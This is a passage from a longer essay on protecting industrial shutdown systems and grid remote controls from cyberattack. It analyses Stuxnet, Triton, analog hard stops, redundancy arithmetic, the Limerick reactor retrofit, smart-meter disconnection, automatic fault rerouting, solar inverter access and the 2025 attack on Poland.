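Refineries, chemical works and nuclear reactors have equipment whose only function is to shut the plant down when a measurement such as pressure or temperature passes a limit. Engineers used to build these shutdown systems from relays and analogue circuits, but many owners have since replaced them with computers, which are easier to test and adjust. However, an intruder who can reprogram the computer can remove the last automatic protection against an explosion while the plant keeps running normally.

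### Why plants keep shutdown separate from control

Suppose a chemical reaction in a tank gives off heat. An ordinary controller continually adjusts a cooling valve to hold the tank at 80 degrees. A separate device, with its own thermometer, shuts off the supply of chemicals if the tank reaches 110 degrees. This device plays no part in making the product and may go years without being triggered.

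The shutdown system needs to be separate from the controller because the controller may be what has failed. If the controller's thermometer sticks at a low reading, the controller closes the cooling valve and the tank overheats. A shutdown device that used the same thermometer would get the same low reading and do nothing. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (Carrone, 2016), a paper from the SLAC accelerator laboratory in California, notes that separating protection from control is the preferred approach in the main international standard. The standard permits a combined system under extra rules.

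Designers usually make the tank's supply valve need power to stay open, so a cut wire or a blackout closes it. Engineers call an automatic shutdown a trip. Tripping on a loss of power works here because the reaction dies down once the supply stops, which leaves the tank in a safe state. The drawback is false trips, since a loose wire stops production even when the tank isn't overheating.

Replacing the relays with a computer makes the system's reliability harder to calculate. Relays wear out at a rate engineers can measure, but software doesn't wear out, and any fault in it was there from the day it was written. Carrone points out that nobody can prove such faults absent, and that testing for long enough to be confident is impractical. If a system fails once in every thousand demands (occasions when the plant needs it), the chance of 3,000 demands in a row without a failure is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰,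 or about 5%. An engineer who wants to be 95% sure that a system fails less often than once in a thousand demands therefore needs about 3,000 demands without a failure. Collecting them would take 3,000 years at a plant that needs its protection once a year. A test rig is much faster, but it only covers the emergencies somebody thought to simulate.

### Stuxnet and the protection system at Natanz

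The best-known attack on a protection system took place at Natanz, where Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges. The malware, Stuxnet, came to light in 2010. *Giving Low-Tech, Industrial-Grade Cyber Defense Its Due* (Buntz, 2018) repeats reports that the American and Israeli governments developed it. The plant's control network had no link to the internet, but engineers configured the controllers from laptops and carried files on USB sticks, and Stuxnet probably got in through those laptops or USB sticks.

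Ralph Langner, a consultant on control-system security, worked out that an early version of Stuxnet attacked the system protecting Iran's centrifuges. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that the centrifuges were an old design that broke often, and that Iran could run them only because this digital system closed valves around each failing machine and released excess gas pressure. Stuxnet took over the system's controllers, stopped the valves from relieving the pressure, and replayed 21 seconds of earlier, normal readings to the plant's own software and the operators' screens. The pressure could then rise without setting off an alarm.

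A later version of Stuxnet left the protection system alone and changed the speed of the rotors. It raised the speed from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed the rotors almost to a stop before speeding them up again. Any screen that took the speed from the infected controller would have kept showing the last normal figure. Langner thinks the staff could have heard the change, without relying on the controllers, if they had taken off their ear protection.

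Nobody outside Iran knows how much damage Stuxnet did. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The three researchers would have expected fewer replacements, even with such an unreliable design, and they consider Stuxnet a possible cause. Langner cautions that other faults could explain the trouble, because there is no information on how many controllers the malware infected.

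Isolating the controllers made the attackers' work harder, but people still had to bring files to them, and the malware could travel with those files. The valves and the displays both relied on one set of computers, so once inside, the malware needed to take over only those computers to disable the protection and hide that it had done so.

Andrew Bochman of Idaho National Laboratory, one of Assante's co-authors on the case for simplicity, said yes when Buntz asked whether a hard-wired vibration sensor could have at least partly thwarted Stuxnet. Natanz already isolated vibrating centrifuges, but it used controllers to do so. Bochman's sensor would have contained no software, so the attackers could not have given it false readings. It would not have saved every rotor, because the rotors vibrate violently at certain speeds below their normal one. Any of them can break while slowing through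 those speeds, even in a proper shutdown, but one unnecessary slowdown is still much better than a month of sabotage.

### The Triton attack in Saudi Arabia

In 2017 intruders reached the shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Hart Energy's *Russian Agents Charged Targeting US Nuclear Plant, Saudi Oil Refinery* identifies the plant as Petro Rabigh, on the Red Sea coast. The plant used Triconex safety controllers, programmable computers made by the French company Schneider Electric. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the intruders moved through the office and control networks to the safety system and installed malware, now called Triton, that altered the controllers' software and gave the intruders complete remote control.

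A plant with a disabled shutdown system runs as usual until something goes wrong, and then the system can't shut it down. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the American indictment alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to let the plant operate unsafely while appearing normal. The indictment charges an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, and no court has tested the allegations.

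The attackers failed because their malware had bugs. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly and shut the plant down, first in June and again in August. According to an article that InfoSec News circulated, the owners blamed the June shutdown on a mechanical glitch and called in investigators only after the second. They therefore ran the plant for about two months while intruders controlled its last protection. The FBI says the intruders later got back into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

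This attack is evidence both for and against simpler shutdown systems. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) reports that the controllers began a safe shutdown when a check on the altered code failed. An old relay can't check itself in this way, but it also has no code for an intruder to alter. The check worked only because the attackers had made mistakes, which they could have corrected if the investigators had not found the malware.

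A physical key switch on the safety controller might also have stopped the attackers. It had one position for running and another for loading new programs. Someone had left it in the programming position while the plant was operating, perhaps so that engineers could make changes without walking to the cabinet. In the running position, the controller does not accept program changes, so the attack would have been much less likely to succeed. The FBI now advises owners to display an alarm whenever the switch is in the programming position and to audit the keys. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises them to remove the key and lock it away.

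Nobody can turn the controller's key switch remotely, but whether it is a non-programmable safeguard depends on its wiring. If turning the key physically breaks the circuit that writes to the controller's memory, no software can override the switch. If the key only changes a setting that the controller's software reads, an intruder who has already altered the software can make it ignore the setting. The two designs look the same from the front of the cabinet, so a buyer has to ask the manufacturer which one it uses.

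### Langner's "analog hard stops"

In 2014, after his work on Stuxnet and three years before Triton, Langner proposed that owners of critical infrastructure back up their digital controls with what he called analog hard stops. *Is Analog the Fix For Cyber Terrorism?* (chicksdaddy, 2014), a summary on the technology site Slashdot, gives his reasoning. He argued that every digital system has vulnerabilities and that no amount of design work and testing can rule out a harmful one. Many nuclear plants still had analogue protection systems, which Langner called immune to cyberattack, though others called them outdated. He wanted governments to support analogue backstops so that owners would have a reason to maintain them and engineers a reason to learn about them.

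According to The Dragon's Tales' *Ralph Langner's Seen the Future and its Analog* (2014), Langner accepted that digital controls are more flexible, that they can be operated from a distance and that far more engineers understand them. But he had little faith in the usual defenses for them. His slides, *The Power of Passive Defense* (2017), compare security patches, antivirus software and password policies to bloodletting, which was best practice in medicine for centuries.

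Other specialists, including Danzig, backed the idea in a press article that appears in El derecho del ciberespacio's *In the Age of Cybercrime, the Best Insurance May Be Analog* (2016). Joe Weiss, a consultant to the power industry, said that several digital layers of protection are in a sense one layer, because an intruder who gets through the first may find the others no different. Perry Pederson, who founded a consultancy with Langner and had worked for the American nuclear regulator, said, "You can't lie to analog equipment." That is a little too strong, because a blocked pipe or a badly calibrated gauge will give an analogue circuit a false reading just as it would a computer, although somebody has to go to the plant to block the pipe.

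A hard stop suits some dangers much better than others. One Slashdot reader gave the lift as an example where it works well. A computer decides which floor to go to, but a switch at each end of the shaft cuts the power to the motor and to the magnets that hold the brakes off. No software can override the switches. A passenger may get stuck, which is unpleasant but safe.

A refinery is harder to shut down. Another reader, who claimed long experience in chemical plants, wrote that it takes many steps in the right order because the operators have to dispose of large amounts of hot, flammable gas. Before digital systems, he wrote, they did this by frantically adjusting dials, and they made mistakes. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but the point is plausible. An analogue device can close a valve at a set pressure, but it would be very hard to build one that runs a long sequence of interdependent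 steps. The same reader said that refinery safety systems were hard-wired and could not be reprogrammed, but Triton showed that at least one refinery had bought a system that could be.

A hard stop also does nothing until the plant reaches the limit. The owner has to set the limit some way above normal operation to avoid false trips, and an attacker can do slow damage while staying below it. Langner thinks the early version of Stuxnet was meant to wear the rotors out rather than destroy them at once. A pressure switch set at the point of immediate danger might never have tripped.

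Even buying analogue equipment is becoming difficult. A self-described British nuclear engineer wrote in the Slashdot discussion that modern temperature instruments often contain a chip, and that his plant could not always tell how the manufacturer had programmed it. He therefore preferred the older type. With a newer instrument, an otherwise analogue trip could have a small computer between the thermometer and the relay.

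Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who had managed research for the Pentagon, said in the 2016 press article that analogue backups across the whole American grid would be prohibitively expensive. Assante thought that digitising and connecting equipment brought more benefit than not doing so in 95% of applications. Neither really disagreed with Langner, who wanted hard stops behind a few critical controls. Roxey's box on the pump motor is one such hard stop.

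### What a second channel adds

Owners of dangerous plants usually install two or more shutdown channels, each a complete chain from sensor to trip, so that the plant still stops if one fails. The second channel helps less if it often fails for the same reason as the first.

Suppose each channel fails on one demand in a thousand, a probability of 0.001. If the failures are independent, both fail together on one demand in a million. Now suppose that the channels are identical and that 5% of failures are shared, because of a design mistake, say, or a technician who miscalibrates both on the same morning. The shared failures alone have a probability of

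0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005.

Failures that the channels don't share coincide with a probability of (0.95 × 0.001)², or less than one in a million, which adds little to the total. The plant is therefore unprotected on about 5 demands in 100,000, fifty times the rate calculated by assuming that the channels fail independently. A third identical channel would barely help, since the shared failures would disable it too.

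Software can make the shared portion much larger. Carrone describes the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996. The rocket had two guidance computers with identical hardware and software. About 39 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, a number grew too large for the software to store, and both computers shut down within a tenth of a second of each other. The rocket veered off course and broke up. The spare computer had been working properly, but it failed too because it ran the same program on the same numbers.

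An attack is the extreme case of redundant channels failing together, as Geer argued, because malware that disables one channel also works on an identical one. The intruder can also create the emergency, so it no longer makes sense to multiply the small probability of an emergency by the small probability that the shutdown system fails. The relevant measure is the probability that the plant still shuts down once the intruder controls the digital channel.

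Suppose the owner replaces the second computer with an old non-programmable channel that fails on one demand in a hundred, ten times as often as the computer. The two channels still share a pipe and a valve, so we assume that 1% of the computer's failures affect both. The table compares this arrangement with the others.

| Second channel | No attack: demands on which the plant fails to stop | Intruder controls the digital equipment |
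|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | Every demand |
| Identical computer, no shared failures | 1 in 1,000,000 | Every demand |
| Identical computer, 5% of failures shared | About 5 in 100,000 | Every demand |
| Non-programmable, fails 1 time in 100 | About 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |

Even without an attack, the poor analogue channel is a better backup for the first computer than a second, identical computer. When the first computer has failed, its twin has also failed about 5% of the time, so a different kind of channel is the better choice if it fails less often than that. This result depends on the 5% figure, which is an assumption. If the twins shared only 1% of their failures, they would be slightly more reliable than the mixed pair in ordinary use, and the owner would be paying for the analogue channel only to protect against attack.

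The analogue channel protects against an intruder who controls the computer only if it can trip the plant on its own. To avoid false trips, owners sometimes require two channels to signal a trip before the plant stops. If one of the two is the computer, an intruder can block its signal and so prevent the analogue channel from stopping the plant. But if either channel can trip the plant alone, a false trip in either one stops the plant.

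### Reactor protection

The two main jobs of a nuclear reactor's protection system are to push control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction, and to start the emergency cooling. A simple device suits the first job because the rods only have to go in once. Cooling is harder because pumps and valves have to work for days after the chain reaction stops, while the fuel goes on producing heat. This heat is about 6% of full power at first, or roughly 200 megawatts for a reactor the size of those at Limerick in Pennsylvania. An intruder who interfered with the pumps and valves could do great harm to a reactor even after it had shut down properly.

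Most American reactors date from a time when protection systems were analogue, and changing them has been slow. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission statement about the Limerick plant (NRC, 2026) says that much of the operating fleet still relies on analogue controls, although operators have upgraded particular pieces of equipment to digital. Digital protection is common elsewhere. Reversemode's *A Practical Analysis of Cyber-Physical Attacks Against Nuclear Reactors* (2024) reports that one digital system, Teleperm XS, is the main line of defence in dozens of reactors in Europe, the United States, Russia and China. It also reports that brand-new Teleperm XS parts were, unexpectedly, for sale on eBay, where an attacker could buy them to practise on.

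Regulators try to keep intruders away from this equipment. American rules require plants to separate protection systems from control systems enough that the protection still works if a control system fails. Each plant must also have an approved cybersecurity plan, and the NRC's guidance for these plans describes nested zones in which data may only flow outwards from the zone that holds the safety systems. This sort of separation has had some success. The Department of Justice says that Russian intelligence officers broke into the business network of the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas, but the computers on that network had no direct connection to the control equipment.

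Shared networks can disable equipment without any intruder. Nuclear Engineering International describes a failure at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in August 2006, when too much traffic on one network disabled the controllers of both pumps that circulate water through the core of Unit 3. The pumps were separate machines, but both stopped, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand.

The NRC has worried about common-cause failure in digital protection since the early 1990s. According to Benner and Arndt in *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure*, its staff advised treating a common-cause software failure as possible but unlikely, and requiring plants to have some way of coping with one. A 1993 NRC policy therefore requires a diverse means of performing any safety function that such a failure could disable, meaning one different enough that the same fault is unlikely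 to affect both. In 2009 the industry argued that risk calculations could make diverse automatic systems unnecessary, but the NRC kept its policy.

The NRC has since become more flexible. In 2022 its staff asked the commission to let risk analysis help decide whether a plant needs a diverse automatic system, and the commission agreed in 2023. Under the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, a plant must still analyse each postulated common-cause failure. If a failure adds enough to the risk and other measures can't deal with it, the plant must provide a diverse means of doing so. Unless it can show that another approach is as safe, the plant must also have displays and manual controls in the main control room that are independent of the new digital system, so that operators can start the most important safety functions themselves.

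The policy addresses design mistakes. The title of the NRC guidance that implements it, *Final Revision to Standard Review Plan Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), refers to common-cause failure "due to latent design defects". Two computers from different manufacturers can satisfy the policy because they are unlikely to contain the same defect. However, an intruder can exploit a different defect in each, and the attackers in Ukraine learned three companies' control systems in about six months.

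### Why Limerick is going digital

On 2 January 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed Constellation to replace several analogue safety systems at its Limerick nuclear plant with a single digital one. The plant's two reactors started up in 1986 and 1990 and are licensed until 2044 and 2049. The NRC says no other operating American plant has been allowed a retrofit on this scale. The long approval process and the expense may have led owners to keep their relays. Constellation applied in September 2022, and the licence amendment, *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (NRC, 2026), lists thirty supplementary letters. The project costs $167 million.

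Constellation (2026) expects the new system to improve reliability, fault diagnosis and "cyber resilience". The first two are easy to believe, because old parts are hard to replace and analogue circuits drift. A trip set at one pressure gradually moves to another, so technicians have to take channels out of service to test and adjust them, and they can make a mistake each time. In the new system the settings are numbers in software, and a self-test constantly checks that nobody has changed them, by accident or on purpose. The claim about cyber resilience is harder to accept for the protection system, because nobody could reach the old analogue circuits over a network.

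Owners also hope for fewer false trips, each of which stops a reactor for a day or more. One of Limerick's reactors produces 1,130 megawatts, so a day's lost output is about 27,000 megawatt-hours, worth some 1.4 million dollars if electricity sells for 50 dollars a megawatt-hour. The voting rule for the channels affects how often false trips happen. Most of the old functions had four channels in two pairs, and acted when at least one channel in each pair gave the signal. The new system acts when any two of the four channels do.

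Suppose each channel has a one in a thousand chance of giving a false signal at a given moment, and the same chance of missing a real emergency. The old arrangement misses an emergency if both channels in either pair fail, which has a probability of about 2 in a million. The new one misses it only if three channels fail, which has a probability of about 4 in a billion. When all four channels are working, the new arrangement is slightly more prone to false trips, because six pairs of channels can cause one instead of four. It does better when a channel is faulty. In the old arrangement, if the faulty channel is stuck giving the signal, a false signal from either channel in the other pair causes a trip, a chance of about 2 in 1,000. In the new arrangement, operators can bypass the faulty channel for several functions while they repair it. A false trip then requires false signals from two of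 the other three channels at once, a chance of about 3 in a million.

These figures assume that the channels fail independently. All four now belong to one digital system, and if they shared 5% of their failures, the chance of missing an emergency would be about 5 in 100,000, so the improvement from 2 in a million to 4 in a billion would make almost no difference. The old channels shared failures too, since the same technicians calibrated them. Measured failure rates would show which system is better, but the NRC's announcement gives none. Showing that the digital system fails less than once in a thousand demands would take 3,000 demands without a failure, or sixty years for fifty reactors that each needed it once a year.

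Limerick has a diverse backup that runs on Ovation, the digital platform that also handles much of the plant's ordinary control, according to *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024). A bug in the main protection system is unlikely to exist in Ovation as well, so the backup should handle the kind of failure the NRC's policy addresses. It offers less protection against an intruder, because both systems are programmable and the backup shares a platform with the controls an attacker would use to create an emergency. A few hard-wired trips for the control rods would cover that case, but the plant would have to keep finding parts for them, and people who can calibrate them, until 2049.

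Constellation is installing the equipment in phases. It will install the new control rooms while the reactors are shut down for refuelling, according to World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project*. Before Unit 1 restarts with the new protection system, the company must finish testing whether critical components can withstand earthquakes, heat and electromagnetic interference. The NRC expects other plants to make similar upgrades.

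## Remote control of meters, power lines and solar inverters

A single command on the electricity network can reach millions of devices, whereas an intruder who disables a plant's shutdown system endangers only that plant. Energy suppliers can disconnect homes through their meters, automatic switches can send power around a damaged line, and manufacturers can change the settings of solar equipment they sold years ago. An intruder could use any of these functions to cut off electricity, but some are more useful than others. The meter switch mainly saves suppliers money on collecting debts. Automatic rerouting roughly halves the supply that customers lose in the faults it responds to. Solar plants need some remote control, but manufacturers have much more of it than they need.

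### The off switch in the meter

Smart electricity meters measure consumption as traditional meters do, but they also exchange messages with the supplier, and many models contain a switch that can disconnect the house remotely. In 2010, when Europe and the United States were starting to install hundreds of millions of smart meters, Anderson and Fuloria warned in *Who controls the off switch?* that the meters would give attackers an easier target. Until then, anyone who wanted to black out a country had to attack power stations and large substations, which their owners were defending increasingly well. With smart meters, an attacker could instead disconnect customers directly through their meters.

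In the worst case the two Cambridge computer scientists imagined, an attacker takes over the central computer that sends orders to the meters and tells all of them to disconnect. The attacker then tells them to change their cryptographic keys, the secret numbers by which a meter recognises a genuine order, so the supplier can't switch them back on. Electricians would have to wire around the meters house by house, and some homes would have no power for weeks. A bad software update could have the same effect without an attacker. Technicians can repair a hundred broken internet routers in a few hours, but repairing eight million electricity meters would take much longer.

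Anderson and Fuloria had no example of such an attack and did not estimate how likely one was. But the switch existed, and suppliers had a good reason for wanting it. European suppliers could not simply cut off a household that stopped paying, but they could move it to prepayment. This often took a court order and a home visit, and in some areas staff faced threats or violence. With a smart meter, suppliers could make the change remotely. The Italian utility ENEL, which had installed more than 30 million smart meters, had made large savings this way. Suppliers could also disconnect a flat between tenants. In a shortage, they could share out power cuts household by household, so that homes on the same line as a police station were no longer spared.

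Debt collection isn't urgent, so the switch is much easier to limit. Anderson and Fuloria suggested that a meter should announce a move to prepayment and then wait about fourteen days, so that an attack would become obvious before anybody lost power. The delay costs the supplier very little, because a household that uses 10 kilowatt-hours a day adds about £15 to its debt in a fortnight at the British daytime price they quote, 11p per kilowatt-hour.

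Power cuts during a shortage can't wait two weeks. For these, they proposed raising the price instead of disconnecting anyone, for example from 15p a kilowatt-hour to 150p for two hours. A household with a battery would switch to it, and one without could still keep the lights on. They also noted that a very high price can itself cut off a household with a prepayment meter by using up its credit. For a household that uses 10 kilowatt-hours a day, ten pounds of credit lasts almost a week at 15p but only sixteen hours at 150p. The meter would therefore need a limit on the price, or on how long a high price could last, that no message could override.

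Their other proposals were meant to limit how many homes one intruder could reach. If a supplier's keys leaked, another company could take over that supplier's meters with the regulator's approval. To slow an attacker who used the same route, the regulator's equipment might normally allow only a few thousand takeovers a day. At 3,000 a day, an attacker would need more than three and a half years to take over four million meters. A company trying to recover the meters would need just as long, unless the regulator could lift the limit in an emergency.

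The system Britain later built applies similar ideas to the disconnection order itself. Orders pass through the Data Communications Company, a central body separate from the suppliers, and a meter obeys an order only if it carries both the supplier's digital signature and a code that the company adds. Each supplier also has a limit based on how many such orders it would normally send in a given period, and the company holds back any beyond that number. If the limit for a supplier with four million customers were 1,000 a day, an intruder in its offices could disconnect 1,000 homes on the first day instead of four million. These checks give less protection against a malicious software update, which could replace the software in the meter that checks the orders.

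### Power lines that reroute supply

Restoring power after an outage is more urgent than dealing with unpaid bills, which can wait two weeks. Households want their power back within minutes, so many utilities have fitted their lines with sensors and remotely controlled switches that find a fault and route electricity around it.

Suppose a line serves 2,000 customers in four sections of 500, and a branch falls on the second section. The repair takes 90 minutes. If everyone waits for it, the total loss in customer-minutes, the industry's usual measure, is

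2,000 × 90 = 180,000.

With automatic switching, sensors locate the damage and the switches on either side of the second section open. The first section gets its power back from the usual substation. Another switch then connects the third and fourth sections to a neighbouring line. If all this takes a minute, the loss is

500 × 90 + 1,500 × 1 = 46,500,

about a quarter of the original figure.

The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of automation, because without it a crew would drive along the line and work the same switches by hand, restoring some customers before the repair. If that took 45 minutes, the loss would be 112,500 customer-minutes, and automation would reduce it by 59% instead of 74%. The neighbouring line also needs spare capacity. Without it, customers on the third and fourth sections have to wait for the repair, and the loss is 135,500 customer-minutes even with automation.

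The best field figures come from utilities that received federal grants to modernise their networks. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) covers 266 occasions between April 2013 and March 2014 when such systems responded to a fault. Without the systems, an average of about 1,740 customers would have lost power for about 77 minutes each, so the faults were similar to the one in the constructed example. The department's tables show that lost customer-minutes fell by 51%, from an estimated 35.8 million to 17.7 million. The number of customers who lost power for five minutes or more fell by 45%, from about 462,000 to 254,000.

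The department's summary claims more than this, with 270,000 fewer customers interrupted and 38 million minutes saved. The second figure can't be right if the tables are correct, because it exceeds the total minutes customers would have lost without the technology. The percentages agree with the tables, so they are safer to use.

Even the percentages depend on the utilities' estimates of what would have happened without automation, since no comparable lines without it served as a control. Several utilities had also chosen lines with a poor record or customers for whom outages were especially costly, so the gain on an average line would probably be smaller. The figures also leave out faults that the system failed to respond to. The U.S. Department of Energy mentions flat batteries as a common maintenance problem, and the Boston utility NSTAR found that its radio network did not reach the new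 switches in several places.

At some utilities the software switched automatically, while at CenterPoint in Houston an operator had to approve the switching, which typically takes five minutes or more. In the constructed example, a five-minute delay raises the loss from 46,500 customer-minutes to 52,500, still far below 180,000. The difference was similarly small in the field, where fully automatic switching cut lost minutes by 53% and operator-approved switching by 47%. Part of that gap may come from differences between the networks.

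The gap is much wider for the number of customers interrupted, which fell by 55% with automatic switching and 35% with an operator's approval. American utilities generally count an interruption only if it lasts at least five minutes, so 1,500 customers whose power is restored after one minute are left out of the statistics. In many states a utility's income depends partly on these statistics, which gives it a financial reason to remove the operator even where customers would gain only a few minutes. An operator's approval protects against mistakes in the software, but much less against an intruder who has taken over the operator's screen, as happened in Ukraine.

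The number of lines one computer can switch matters more against this sort of intruder. Gulf Power in Florida installed small groups of two or three controllers that communicated directly with each other. An intruder in one group could black out only a line or two, unless the same switches also took orders from a control room. Georgia Power had automatic switching on more than 250 lines serving over 360,000 customers, and planned to put the switches that join neighbouring lines under one central system. A central system has better information about which lines have spare capacity, but an intruder who gets into it can switch off more lines. Remote software updates extend an intruder's reach further. Pepco Holdings, whose systems ran from computers in individual substations, was moving towards updating its devices by radio so that technicians wouldn't have to travel to them.

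An intruder who misused these switches could cause a large blackout, but probably not a long one, because the fuses and breakers that protect against overload are still on the line and crews can reset most switches by hand. The benefit is also large compared with the cost. Nexant's *ICE Calculator Case Study Details* (2015) reports that the automated network in Chattanooga, Tennessee, costs $5.6 million a year and saves homes and businesses an estimated $26.8 million in outage costs, not counting severe storms. The utility doesn't receive those savings, but keeping the power on is the network's core mission, so this automation passes Danzig's test much more easily than a switch for collecting debts.

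### How much solar power one manufacturer can command

Solar panels produce direct current, and an inverter turns it into the alternating current that homes and the grid use. The inverter also controls how much power the panels send out and at what voltage. According to the International Energy Agency's commentary *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026), solar now supplies nearly 9% of the world's electricity, and none of it would work without inverters. Most modern inverters connect to the internet, and manufacturers use the connection to monitor them, diagnose faults and install new software.

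A manufacturer may therefore be able to command far more power than any single power station produces. *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the consultancy DNV wrote for the trade association SolarPower Europe, reports that the Chinese company Huawei shipped inverters with a capacity of 114 gigawatts to Europe between 2015 and 2023, about a third of the total. DNV assumes that a manufacturer can reach 70% of the capacity it has sold, which would give Huawei about 80 gigawatts. On the same assumption, DNV counts seven manufacturers with more than 10 gigawatts each, although its published shipment figures yield only six.

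The 70% is a guess, and these figures are capacities, so they overstate what the panels produce at any moment, which at night is nothing. But even at a quarter of capacity, the Huawei inverters that can be reached remotely would be supplying 20 gigawatts. DNV's simulations suggest that an attacker in control of 3 gigawatts could significantly affect the European grid.

Switching off 3 gigawatts alone might not be enough to cause a blackout. In 2023 two French nuclear reactors stopped together, removing 2.66 gigawatts from the grid. The grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz, fell only to about 49.88, well above the level at which utilities start to disconnect customers automatically. DNV is more worried about voltage. Inverters can push the local voltage up or down, and an attacker who made thousands of them alternate between the two might trip the protection on nearby power stations, disconnecting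 them too. DNV concedes that it is unclear how much the grid's own voltage controls would counteract this. It also left the detailed assumptions and results out of the public version, so outsiders can't check the 3-gigawatt figure.

European manufacturers would gain from restrictions on their Chinese competitors, which is a reason to read an industry association's report with some care. However, the report's concerns also apply to European companies. More than a dozen manufacturers, including Western ones, control well over 3 gigawatts. The Chinese government might order a Chinese manufacturer to misuse its access, but a criminal or a foreign intelligence service could break into a German manufacturer's systems.

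### Why solar plants can't all go offline

Disconnecting the inverters from the internet and letting them run is an obvious remedy that would have little effect on a single rooftop system, but it can cause problems on a grid with a lot of solar power. Supply and demand have to match from moment to moment, and such a grid will sometimes have more electricity than it can use.

Suppose that on a sunny Sunday in May, with the factories closed, a region uses 10 gigawatts while its solar panels could produce 12. Batteries and power lines to neighbouring regions can take one of the two spare gigawatts. Somebody has to turn down the other gigawatt, the output of 100,000 roofs producing 10 kilowatts each, and turn it back up when a cloud arrives. Crews going from roof to roof, as the Ukrainian crews went from substation to substation, could not do this in a week.

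Inverters can respond to some grid problems without any connection. Surplus power raises the grid's frequency, and European inverters automatically reduce their output when it rises too far. This simple safeguard works well for a continental surplus, but it doesn't help with one overloaded line, because the frequency is almost the same from Portugal to Poland. A simple rule can also go wrong everywhere at once. German inverters once had to switch off completely at 50.2 hertz, which was harmless while there were few of them. As their number grew, Germany realised that they might all switch off together and had to have many of them adjusted.

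The grid operator needs some way to turn down the solar plants in its area, but this does not mean the manufacturer needs to be able to switch off every inverter it has sold. SEIA (2026), the American solar industry's association, defends remote access under proper controls, partly because companies use it to fix security flaws. An inverter that is never updated keeps every flaw it shipped with. But a manufacturer can offer a patch for the owner to install without being able to change the inverter's output at will.

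In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament voted 79 to 1, with six abstentions, to block Chinese companies' remote access to solar farms, wind farms and batteries larger than 100 kilowatts, the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT (2024) reported. The country had more than 1,000 solar and wind farms above that size. According to pv magazine's *Lithuania bans remote Chinese access to solar, wind, storage devices* (2024), the law stops manufacturers from hostile countries from remotely switching equipment on or off or changing its power. The law has applied to new plants since May 2025 and to existing ones since May 2026.

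Lithuanians can still buy and install Chinese inverters. pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar* explains that the manufacturer may no longer update or maintain them remotely without involving a third party. This keeps costs down because owners can keep most of their equipment, but it leaves two gaps. First, a third party can refuse to pass on a suspicious command, but it may not recognise a harmful update. DNV says that ordinary security tests rarely find hidden code unless they happen to trigger it, and that reviewing all the source code is often impractical. Second, the law leaves out most homes. At 10 kilowatts a roof, it takes 300,000 homes with solar to reach 3 gigawatts, which is more than Lithuania is likely to have but not many for Europe as a whole.

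### The attack on Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers damaged control equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. Each farm feeds the grid through an unstaffed substation, which the local grid operator monitors and controls remotely. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams, describes how the attackers got in. Every substation had a firewall whose remote login was open to the internet and required only a password. Behind the firewall, many devices still had their factory default passwords.

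The attackers concentrated on the equipment that connected the farms to the grid operators. They loaded corrupted software into some of the controllers that relay readings and commands, making those controllers restart endlessly, and erased the files on others. They also changed the network addresses and passwords of the converters on the same link so that repairs would take longer.

The grid operators could no longer monitor or command the farms, but the turbines and panels kept generating because they did not need the link to run. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation too. But losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day. A long loss of control in May might have caused more trouble, because operators who urgently needed less power could not have ordered the farms to cut their output.

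Some of the local safeguards failed. In two cases the attackers erased files on digital protection relays, which disconnect equipment when there is a short circuit, and the relays shut down. Older electromechanical relays have no files to erase. However, complicated software protected another target, a power station that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. The attackers had been stealing information there for months, but when they tried to wipe its computers, a security program recognised the attack and blocked it.

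The attackers had also reached a smaller heat and power plant, which supplies 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) traces their route back to a wind farm. A mobile router there connected the substation to the grid operator over a private mobile network, which isn't open to the public internet. From the router, the attackers searched that network and found a controller at the heat and power plant that still had its factory password. They used the controller to enter the plant's own network and spent a week exploring it. On the morning of the 29th, they stopped several PLCs and locked them with a new password. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down.

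The plant's customers kept their heat and electricity. Starting at about 7:30 a.m., staff reset the PLCs and reloaded the programs from backups while the attackers were still in the network. The staff did not know this was an attack and blamed contractors working at the plant. CERT Polska investigated only because it knew about the wind farms.

The grid operator required commands to travel over a restricted serial link, which made it harder for an intruder at a wind farm to get into the operator's systems. But nobody had set rules for the router's administration page, and the private network let any device on it contact any other. The sites only need to communicate with the operator, so 1,000 sites need 1,000 connections. Letting the sites contact each other as well allows 499,500 more. CERT Polska recommends blocking those connections unless a site needs one. It found that open networks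 like this are common in Poland and believes that other countries have them too.

The attack would have been possible under a law like Lithuania's, because the attackers got in through an American firewall and a Lithuanian router rather than relying on a manufacturer's access. CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's FSB security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026).

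### Who needs the command, and how fast

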